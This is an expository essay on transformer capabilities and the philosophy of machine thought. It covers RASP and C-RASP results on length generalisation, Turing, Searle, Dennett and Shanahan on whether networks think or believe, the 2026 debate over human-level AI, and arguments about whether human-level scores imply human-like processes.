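A RASP program also predicts how large a transformer a task needs. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, such as reversing a sequence and checking brackets, and trained transformers of the predicted sizes. The best transformer for each task was at least 99.5% accurate on seven tasks and 96% accurate on the eighth. When they removed a layer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, though on the simplest bracket task it fell only from 99.3% to 96.9%. In the letter-counting task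 with a marker, the trained transformer's attention closely resembled the program's selection matrix.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

A network that solves short problems may have learned a general method or one that works only at those lengths. Researchers can check which by training it on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to pass this test if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. The training examples must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on them. A RASP-L program can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

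They found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols. Transformers trained on these tasks did well on longer inputs. For example, those trained to count on sequences of 60 or more were almost perfect up to 150. The researchers found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition, or copying a sequence with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

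Someone who imagines doing the two copying tasks themselves would miss a difference between them. A person copies both "a c d b" and "a b a a b" by keeping track of their place. A transformer can copy the first by finding the earlier occurrence of the letter it has just written and producing the letter that followed it. This rule doesn't give a single answer for the second sequence, because "a" is followed once by "a" and twice by "b".

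Researchers already knew that transformers struggled with parity and addition, so explaining those failures wasn't much of a test. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the tasks to allow shorter programs. In ordinary addition the model has to write the leftmost digit first, although a carry from the far right may change it, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. The researchers labelled the digits by place and had the model write the answer backwards. Most transformers trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With the same labels but the answer in the usual order, none handled carries longer than those in training until the researchers added more long carries to the training examples. Parity also improved when the model wrote "even" or "odd" after each 1.

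Writing out steps that seem natural to people can also make a task harder for a network. When Zhou and colleagues had transformers write out intermediate steps before naming the most frequent symbol, the models learned more slowly and got more final answers wrong. Producing these steps required a more complicated program than the original task did.

The conjecture still had two gaps. A short program may exist even if no one has found it, and training may not find it even if it exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the second problem, arguing that a large, randomly initialised transformer would tend to mix many computations together. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) proposed running the same layers more times on longer problems, which improved results on copying, parity and addition. We would expect this improvement if the fixed number of steps was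 part of the difficulty.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed the first gap with C-RASP, a precisely defined programming language built around counting. They proved that if a task has a program in their version of C-RASP, transformers that learn it on short inputs will also handle longer ones, given an idealised form of training. They also proved that some tasks, including parity and copying arbitrary sequences, have no such program. Copying has none because the transformers their theory covers can pass only a small summary from the first half of an input to the second. The summary's size grows with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 binary digits contains 1,000 bits of information.

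They tested this on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 artificial languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. The transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and were tested on strings of 101 to 150. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. In one of those four, the strings are made of a, b and e, and the last letter other than e must be b. A person can check this by reading back from the end to the first letter that isn't e. C-RASP can count letters or look a fixed distance back, but that letter may be any distance from the end. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, did well on all 17 languages, so the difficulty comes from how transformers work and not from neural networks in general.

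C-RASP has since become the standard tool for such questions, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), though its guarantees still depend on idealised training. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss the more practical problem that, for C-RASP as a whole, no general procedure can calculate how long the training examples must be. The theory can therefore guarantee eventual success on a task that transformers fail in practice. For example, parity has a C-RASP program if the input contains at most 50 a's, but in experiments transformers still don't generalise to longer inputs.

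Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that program length explains this. A program can check for more than 50 a's with one comparison, but to check for an even number up to 50, it has to list the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on. For two restricted forms of C-RASP that cover both tasks, they proved that the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with program size. The bound is therefore enormous for the parity task but manageable for the simple threshold. Since it is only an upper limit, the parity task might not need that many examples.

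### How much better does it predict?

None of these studies measured which tasks people expected a transformer to manage, so we can't compare the results directly with ordinary self-projection. The cases above do show where self-projection would give a different answer from considering the network's own conditions. The second column below is a judgement about what most people would find easy.

| Task on a long input | For a person | Short program? | Trained transformers |
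|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | Tedious | Yes | Mostly succeed |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Easy | Yes | Succeed |
| Copy a sequence of a's and b's | Easy | No | Fail |
| Tell whether the number of 1s is even | Easy | No | Fail |
| Tell whether the last letter other than e is b | Easy | No | Fail |

Predicting from human difficulty gives the right result only in the second row, while predicting from whether a short program exists gives the right result in all five. These examples are hand-picked, but Huang and colleagues took the 17 languages from a 2020 study, which is older than RASP. On tasks of this kind, imagining the solution under the network's restrictions is clearly the better guide. Zetzsche and colleagues call C-RASP the most predictive account they know of.

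This method takes much more work, however, and applies to far fewer questions. The tests used transformers trained from scratch on a single artificial task. A current chat assistant has read about parity, can write out its steps and may be able to run a program, so its failures may not match the table. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a good language model or translation system in RASP, because nobody can write such a program in any programming language. Nor can anyone predict whether an assistant will misread a contract by looking for a short program that reads contracts. For such questions, the training text and the training objective may be better guides.

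Even on a simple task, a person who follows the network's restrictions may still be wrong about the method it uses. Weiss and colleagues wrote a sorting program that needed two layers, but transformers with one layer sorted just as well. These transformers spread their attention fairly evenly over the input, apparently because they had learned to count how often each symbol occurred and derive the sorted order from the counts. This works when there are few possible symbols, as there were in the training data. The researchers' program was more general, and they discovered the difference only by removing a layer and looking at the attention patterns.

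## Does it make sense to say that a network thinks?

Even if researchers could describe every step a network takes to sort a list, people could still disagree about whether those steps amount to thinking. Some would disagree only about what the word "thinking" means, while others would disagree about how the network will behave on its next task. Arguments about thinking machines often mix these two disagreements, so it helps to identify each argument's assumptions and what would follow if it were right.

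### A game and a submarine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) refused to start from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because that would mean settling the question by opinion poll. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

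Turing defended the imitation game by comparing machines with other people. We can't feel other people's thoughts, so if we required that as proof of thinking, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Instead, we follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He assumed that we credit other people with thought because of what they say and do, and that we shouldn't demand more of a machine. If both assumptions are true, a machine that converses as well as a person deserves the same credit.

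Turing did not claim that a machine that passed the imitation game would think as people do. He raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and he called this objection very strong. But it shows only that a thinking machine might fail the game, and gives no reason to doubt that a machine that passes is thinking.

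Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a March 2025 study people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. Anyone who accepts both of Turing's premises therefore has to take seriously the idea that this model was thinking. To reject that idea, a critic needs to explain what else a machine should have to show.

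Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question in a 1984 lecture, *The threats to computing science*, as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the Atlantic underwater whatever verb we use. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, although their wings don't flap, but they don't say that submarines swim, and this difference needs no engineering explanation.

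The comparison partly supports both sides. A submarine does cross the ocean, but by a different method from a swimmer's, and whether we call it swimming changes neither fact.

But people draw more conclusions from "think" than from "swim". If a colleague has thought about a contract, we expect her to have noticed any clauses that conflict and to know which parts she didn't understand. Someone who hears that a network has thought about the contract may expect the same, and may be wrong. Dijkstra described this kind of problem in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, where he complained that people describe new things with old words that don't quite fit.

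### Functionalism and the Chinese Room

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, an entirely mechanical computer, in the 1830s but never finished it. Turing pointed out that, given enough storage and time, it could have computed anything an electronic computer can. He concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is a superficial similarity, and that we should look for similarities of function instead.

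Functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed in the 1960s, holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. For example, Ben's belief that it is raining comes from seeing drops on the window and, together with his wish to stay dry, makes him pick up an umbrella. If thinking consists of having states with the right causal roles, and states of transistors can have those roles, then running on transistors doesn't prevent a network from thinking.

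This conclusion is modest because a particular network's states may not have the right roles. Text about rain may lead a language model to recommend an umbrella, but the model doesn't get wet or pick up an umbrella itself. Functionalists disagree about how much of the role is necessary. If a rough match is enough, a large company might count as having beliefs, a problem Ned Block called liberalism. If every detail has to match, an octopus might not count, which he called chauvinism.

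A functionalist considers both a network's behaviour and the process that produces it, so studies of a network's internals could count for or against the claim that it thinks. Critics sometimes confuse functionalism with behaviourism, which considers only outward behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, for instance, describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

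John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take the answers for a native speaker's, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program, he argued, has nothing that he lacks. He later set out the reasoning in steps:

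1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Thoughts have content, which means that they are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

According to the systems reply, the story of the room fails to support the third step. Searle plays the part of the computer's processor, and nobody thinks the processor understands Chinese by itself. The whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand it.

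Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can grant this and say that his head now contains two sets of beliefs. Asked in Chinese about his favourite food, he might write the characters for "dumplings", although he hates dumplings and would say so in English, so his own beliefs don't explain the Chinese answer. Searle found it absurd that a second subject inside him might understand Chinese, but his own failure to understand it doesn't rule that out.

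The Chinese Room is itself a case of self-projection. Searle puts himself in the machine's place, finds no understanding there and concludes that the machine has none. In 1990 he adapted the story to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who each do the work of one unit. Intuitions about such a scene are hard to trust. For a network that uses 100 billion weights per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. This makes the story weak evidence for the third step, though it doesn't refute that step.

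*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) offers a more direct challenge, based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a word gets its meaning from the history of its use and doesn't need an accompanying mental state. Language models learn from that history and reuse words in ways that depend on it, so by this account their output has meaning, although they achieve this in a non-human way. Searle could accept that and still conclude that the models don't understand, because words can have meaning even when the thing that presents them understands nothing, as with a railway timetable.

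### Beliefs as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett asked what we gain when we credit something with beliefs. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We could instead predict its behavior from the laws of physics or from how it is designed to work. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system by taking the intentional stance, and couldn't in practice predict it otherwise, then it has beliefs in the only sense that matters.

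We gain nothing by saying that a thermostat has beliefs. We can say that it believes the room is at 17°C, wants it to be at 20°C and will therefore turn on the heating. That prediction is correct, but "it turns on the heating below 20°C" predicts the same thing in fewer words.

Treating a chess program as if it had beliefs and goals makes its moves much easier to predict. A player can't calculate its next move from millions of lines of code or weights, but she can assume that it knows the rules, wants to win and has seen that her bishop is undefended. She then expects it to take the bishop, and it usually does. This stance assumes that the program will do what is rational, but not that it pictures the board or reaches its move the way she would.

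A language model is a harder case because its behaviour is less consistent. If we say a model believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway, we should expect it to give the same answer in French, to place the Norwegian parliament in Oslo and to correct someone who writes that the capital is Bergen. If it does all of this, attributing the belief has let us predict many responses that nobody could have worked out from the weights. If it names a different capital when the question is reworded, the attribution has failed, and on Dennett's account the model had at most part of the belief. We also need to allow for role play, since a model writing a confused tourist's lines may well name the wrong capital.

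The usual objection is that this view attributes beliefs to too many things. Dennett himself considered the idea that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excluded the lectern because everyone could already predict, without attributing beliefs to it, that it would stay put. He did allow the thermostat a very minimal kind of belief, and saw no sharp line between it and more complicated systems. Searle took this as a reason to reject such theories, because he thought the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

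Another worry is that the stance depends on our ignorance. Someone who could calculate a chess program's every operation wouldn't need to mention beliefs, and it would be odd if the program lost its beliefs because a cleverer observer appeared. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the pattern exists whether or not anyone relies on it. An observer who tracked only the electrical signals would miss what several different chess programs have in common when they all take the bishop. This is a good answer, but it supports only a claim about patterns in behaviour, not about the methods that produce them.

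### Where everyday words come from

People often talk about gadgets as if they had beliefs, for example by saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. This is called taking the intentional stance. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers it harmless in the phone's case because nobody goes on to treat the phone as if it could really think. He worries that people take the same words more seriously when they talk about a chatbot.

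In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. It seems natural to say that both of them knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to find out and could look at a map if she doubted him. BOT's software adds her question to a hidden text that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, and the model continues the text with likely words. Shanahan's argument runs roughly as follows:

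1. Nothing counts as having beliefs about the world, in the full sense, unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A bare language model only gives probabilities for the next token, and a simple chatbot adds little more than turn-taking.
3. So neither has beliefs in the full sense.

He also argues that knowing which words follow others is different from knowing facts. A model may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". But if that meant knowing where Burundi is, then knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing "that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

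The example shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but a network might still need something like the second to be good at the first. Keeping track of where countries are could help it predict many sentences about borders, routes and wars. Shanahan considered this but replied that a bare model's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. That seems too strong. Facts are good predictors of what comes next in accurate writing, so training could produce a mechanism that tracks the truth fairly closely. The model still couldn't check facts against the world, and the first premise requires that ability.

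Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), object to the step from "it predicts tokens" to "it only predicts tokens". They think the second description leaves out too much, just as saying that a model only crunches numbers would leave out the useful fact that training rewards it for its predictions. Their argument makes room for a higher-level description, but it doesn't establish that this description should include "belief".

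Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he never meant his earlier paper to reduce chatbots to token prediction. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for them where it would be for a person who said the same thing. In his view, the word originally applies to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A person asked whether a pot is full can walk over and look, but a chatbot limited to text can't. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as developers give systems images, web access, the ability to run code and finally a body.

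Many current assistants already have the first three, so they come closer to meeting his own standard than BOT did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly argues that when a system feeds the results of its actions back to the model, predicting the next token can become a way of choosing what to do. One such system, GeneGPT, gave an older OpenAI model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without tools. A high score doesn't show that such a system revises its answers as Bob would, but an experimenter can easily test this by letting it look up something that contradicts its first answer and seeing what it does next.

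Shanahan found "reason" harder to judge than "believe". If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can work this out without ever having encountered a squirgle. A language model's lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't rule out saying that it reasons. For Shanahan, the test was whether the process follows the logic, as it does in a theorem prover, a program built so that each step preserves truth. He thought that nobody could fully trust a language model's arguments without examining its internal workings and finding a mechanism of that kind.

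### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment that went much further than Shanahan would. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. The four researchers, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common definition of general intelligence, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

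Their argument resembles Turing's. We judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. The best models already meet the first two, and few people reach the third. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

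Chen and colleagues answer several objections by asking whether we would apply them to a person or an alien. A model has no body, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. A model acts only when prompted, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. A model needs far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is no worse than one who took one.

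In a comment on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Daniel Story pointed out a difficulty with the first of these answers. Controlling a body is one of the things people can do, so if the definition covers nearly all of them, excluding it needs a better reason than that requiring it is biased towards humans. The word "almost" in the definition may allow this exclusion, but then it matters a good deal what else the word allows to be excluded.

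A comment signed by the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the comparison with other people. A large enough table of stored replies, like a machine that Block once imagined, could produce the right answers without any intelligence. Maudlin argues that when we infer that a person is intelligent, we also rely on knowing that she has a human brain and isn't getting the answers from a phone. Knowing how a computer produced its answers is relevant in the same way, so using that knowledge isn't bias.

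He is right about the evidence, and his argument weakens the rule that we should judge by behaviour alone. But he also holds that calling others intelligent means saying they do something appropriately similar to what we do. Chen and colleagues reject this requirement of similarity. According to Johnson, they regard the human brain as only one possible design for intelligence.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the mechanism alone can't explain.

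This standard looks impossible to meet. Everything a network does comes from its weights and its input, just as everything a person does presumably comes from the brain and what reaches it. If a complete account of the mechanism ruled out understanding, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in people too. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that a model will produce a likely token doesn't explain why a correct proof was likely. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

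In June 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave different reasons for doubt in her Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*. She disputes the kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues rely on, though she doesn't mention their *Nature* comment. She argues that test scores are a poor guide to what a model can do outside the test, partly because similar questions may have been in its training data. She also thinks that models fail in ways people don't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever their size. Mitchell reports that every model Apple researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

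Mitchell adds that people learn by acting in the world, with bodies, curiosity and things they care about, while language models learn from text. Learning differently doesn't guarantee thinking differently, so this part of her argument is weaker than the part about errors. She concludes that if models have any internal picture of the world, it isn't like ours. But she accepts that they can replace human intelligence in some areas.

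The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Mitchell by describing her view of AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. Chen and colleagues call the new machines "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". Chen and colleagues mainly argue that models are human-level, while Mitchell mainly argues that models aren't human-like, so both could be right.

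### Doing without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to find out whether a dispute is only about a word. Both sides stop using the word and see whether they can still find something to disagree about. If "think", "understand" and "intelligent" are off limits, the disputes come apart like this:

| Dispute | What remains without the word | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
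| Does a machine that matches people in conversation think? (Turing, Dijkstra) | Nothing, if both sides agree on what it can do and how | A decision about usage |
| Does intelligence require a body or goals of its own? | Nothing, unless someone predicts that a system without them will fail at particular tasks | A decision about usage, or tests of those tasks |
| Does the Chinese Room understand? | Whether anything in the room has thoughts with content | No test of its answers, which are perfect by assumption |
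| Does a chatbot have beliefs? (Shanahan, Dennett) | Whether its answers stay consistent and change with new evidence | Rewording questions and supplying contrary evidence |
| Must intelligence work as ours does? (Maudlin, Chen and colleagues) | Whether a network's steps resemble a person's | Studies of errors and of the network's internals |
| Are models as general as people? (Mitchell, Chen and colleagues) | Whether success on one problem carries over to similar ones | New and reworded problems, given to models and people |

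Searle's dispute with the functionalists differs from the others. The two sides disagree about whether there is any understanding in the room at all, not just about a word, but they expect the room to give the same answers.

The last dispute in the table has the clearest practical consequences. Mitchell expects a model that solves one problem to fail unexpectedly on a similar one more often than a person would. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that good scores on many tests aren't enough to establish general intelligence, and cites an economist's estimate that automation by AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues don't count profitability as part of intelligence, so a low figure wouldn't change their minds. Poor results on unfamiliar problems should change their minds, because they credit models with flexible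 competence. But people also make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant numbers, and "almost all cognitive tasks" allows some failures. Each side could claim the same result as support unless both agree beforehand how much worse than people a model must do to count as lacking flexible competence.

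## Does a human-level result show a human-like process?

Chen and colleagues claim that current models are as intelligent as people, not that they work as people do. Plenty of people add the second claim without noticing. If a model passes a law exam, they suppose that it picked out the relevant rule and applied it to the facts, because a law student would. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

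1. People do well on this exam by applying legal rules to the facts.
2. The model does as well as people on this exam.
3. Anything that does as well as people on a task does it the way people do.
4. Therefore the model applies legal rules to the facts.

Any of the premises can fail. Some students pass partly by recognising questions from past papers. The model's training text may have included close copies of the questions, and the model might do much worse than the students on a new exam. Even when the first two premises are true, the conclusion depends on the third, which is false. The calculator that works in binary multiplies as well as any schoolchild without using a times table.

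### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block described a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing and store them all in a machine. Each time an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line. For that hour, it would converse as well as the programmers do. Because the machine only looks up its replies, Block concluded that it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

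Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The third premise is still false, because it covers anything that could match people's results, however impractical. In practice, though, a language model has far too few weights to store a reply to every conversation, so it must use a method that needs less storage. A table is still practical for a small task such as noughts and crosses, which has only a few thousand positions. A program can play it faultlessly by looking up each one.

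### Pylyshyn's two grades, and a third

The third premise doesn't account for Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. An exam score doesn't establish even weak equivalence, which would require the same answer to every question, including the same wrong answers.

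In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn proposed testing for strong equivalence by measuring how the time a system takes varies from one problem to another. Long multiplication takes about as many steps for 37 × 99 as for 37 × 24, but a device that multiplies by adding 37 repeatedly needs 99 additions for the first and 24 for the second. Timing many such problems could distinguish the two methods even if neither made mistakes. Overall speed doesn't matter, since transistors are faster than neurons whatever the method. Pylyshyn also accepted evidence about intermediate steps, such as what people say when they think aloud.

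Another test identifies basic operations, which Pylyshyn argued can't change with what a person believes or is trying to do. When people picture a map and imagine travelling between two places on it, they take longer if the places are further apart. Some psychologists concluded that the mind holds something like a picture and has to scan across it. But when Pylyshyn and a colleague gave people a task that used an imagined map but didn't involve imagining the journey, distance no longer affected how long they took. He concluded that people had been using their knowledge of journeys to simulate one, so the scanning wasn't a basic operation.

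These tests are hard to apply to a language model. A forward pass on a text of a given length takes about the same time no matter how difficult the question is, so researchers need a substitute for reaction time, such as the length of the chain of thought. They also have no agreed list of the brain's basic operations to compare with the network's.

Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for systems made of different materials. In August 2026 they proposed an intermediate grade of equivalence, based on seven features of working something out. These include making and revising many attempts, returning to the same material over time, and resisting a confident answer when the problem is unclear. They call this grade "strong equivalence", which was Pylyshyn's term for his own standard, and rename his "hard equivalence". They find that current AI agents have some of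 the features, only appear to have others, and never decide for themselves what the problem is.

By their account, a swarm of bees choosing a nest site goes through the same cycle of trial and revision as a mathematician. So a model could match people on all seven features and still multiply or read a contract quite differently from any of them. The new grade is more useful for comparing how people and machines carry out long projects than for finding out how a network answers an exam question.

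### An argument the wrong way round

Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain face the same problem. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, took claims from published papers and restated them in formal logic. The pattern they found was this:

1. If a model's results correlate with people's behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do.
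2. This model's results correlate with people's.
3. Therefore this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would openly defend the first premise. Researchers already accept that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two clocks may look identical from the outside and both tell the time, although one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. Studying the chip would not show how the cogs turn.

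Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the first premise inconsistently. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network will label it a gibbon. This network is plainly not doing what people do, so by the first premise its results on ordinary photographs shouldn't correlate with people's. They do correlate, and researchers usually respond by proposing changes to the network's training or design rather than give up the premise.

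Researchers can defend the reverse of the premise, that if a model does what people do, its results will correlate with people's. But using that to infer from a correlation that the model does what people do is affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

A human-level result can still be some evidence of a human-like process, just as a wet street is some evidence of rain. Few scientists think that a correlation proves a shared mechanism, and Guest and Martin object less to papers that say only that a model "may" resemble the brain. They insist that even a probabilistic argument must start with the conditional the right way round. Bayes' rule does this, since it starts from how likely the result would be if the process were shared.

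### How much evidence is a good score?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a model shares people's process for a task, at some agreed level of detail. If it does, it has a 0.9 probability of reaching a human-level score. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.6, because training rewards good answers whatever method produces them. These numbers are invented. After the model reaches a human-level score, the probability of a shared process is:

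(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The score is evidence, but it only raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.39. Next, the same person checks whether the model gets the same questions wrong as people do, and in the same way. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.8 if the process is shared and 0.1 if it isn't:

(0.39 × 0.8) ÷ (0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

A match in errors is much stronger evidence of a shared process than a good score is. The match is eight times as likely with a shared process as without one, while a good score is only one and a half times as likely.

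The second calculation assumes that, whichever process the model uses, its score doesn't affect the chance that its errors match people's. It also assumes that a different process would rarely produce human mistakes. That is doubtful for a model trained on human writing, which contains such mistakes. If a different process had a 0.5 probability of matching people's errors, the final figure would be 0.51 instead of 0.84.

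A very high score can be evidence against a human-like process. A system that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly and without error is less likely to use a schoolchild's method than one that sometimes makes carrying errors.

### Do hard tasks leave only a few methods?

The strongest argument for the original inference is that a process unlike the human one has much less than a 0.6 probability of reaching a human-level score on difficult tasks. If that probability were only 0.1, the score alone would raise the probability of a shared process from 0.3 to 0.79.

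In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins gave a reason to think that a human-level result does show a human-like process. They called it the contravariance principle. As *Contravariance Theory* (2026) summarises it, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike in important respects. A network could tell photographs of cows from photographs of ships in many ways, including by checking for grass. Far fewer methods would let it name any object from any angle in any light, and perhaps all of them have something in common with human vision.

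Cao and Yamins stated this informally, without defining how to measure a task's difficulty or count its solutions. *Contravariance Theory* gives a mathematical version for minimal networks, roughly those with nothing the task doesn't require. It shows that for common types of unit, if two such networks solve the same hard tasks, one network's activations must be fixed weighted sums of the other's. But a language model with billions of weights is unlikely to be minimal for any single task, and a brain isn't built from those units, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the two are alike.

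Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related proposal about networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the proposal is that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or some handle images and others text. One way to test this is to compare which items each network represents as similar. If the three nearest neighbours of "trout" are salmon, carp and pike in one network and salmon, carp and shark in another, the overlap is two out of three. Researchers average this overlap over many items.

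Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by calculating the scores the networks would get by chance if the items were shuffled. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

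In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself could have removed the effect. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score, and they showed that correcting this maximum can make a growing similarity disappear. Shi and colleagues regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. The agreement about neighbours has therefore held up better than the wider claim.

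*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis's further inference that similar representations all capture a single underlying reality. Some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations. Even if it doesn't, similarity between networks is weak evidence that they resemble people, since networks often share designs, training methods and much of their training text. Representations are also only part of a process, so two systems could share them and still work differently, just as two drivers can plan different routes with the same map.

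Linguists and psychologists argued about the same principle in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In one commentary, Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written. He saw no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as ours. He also doubted that contravariance applies to language, which he thinks is hard partly because it consists of several distinct problems. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that psychologists have exaggerated how separate these problems are, and cited evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together. They added that although convergence is possible, it doesn't necessarily happen.

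Resnik's other example was that sharks hunt by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so two animals can solve the same hard problem by different means. Futrell and Mahowald answered that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying sharks. They probably would, but that is a reason to study language models, not evidence that the models work like people.

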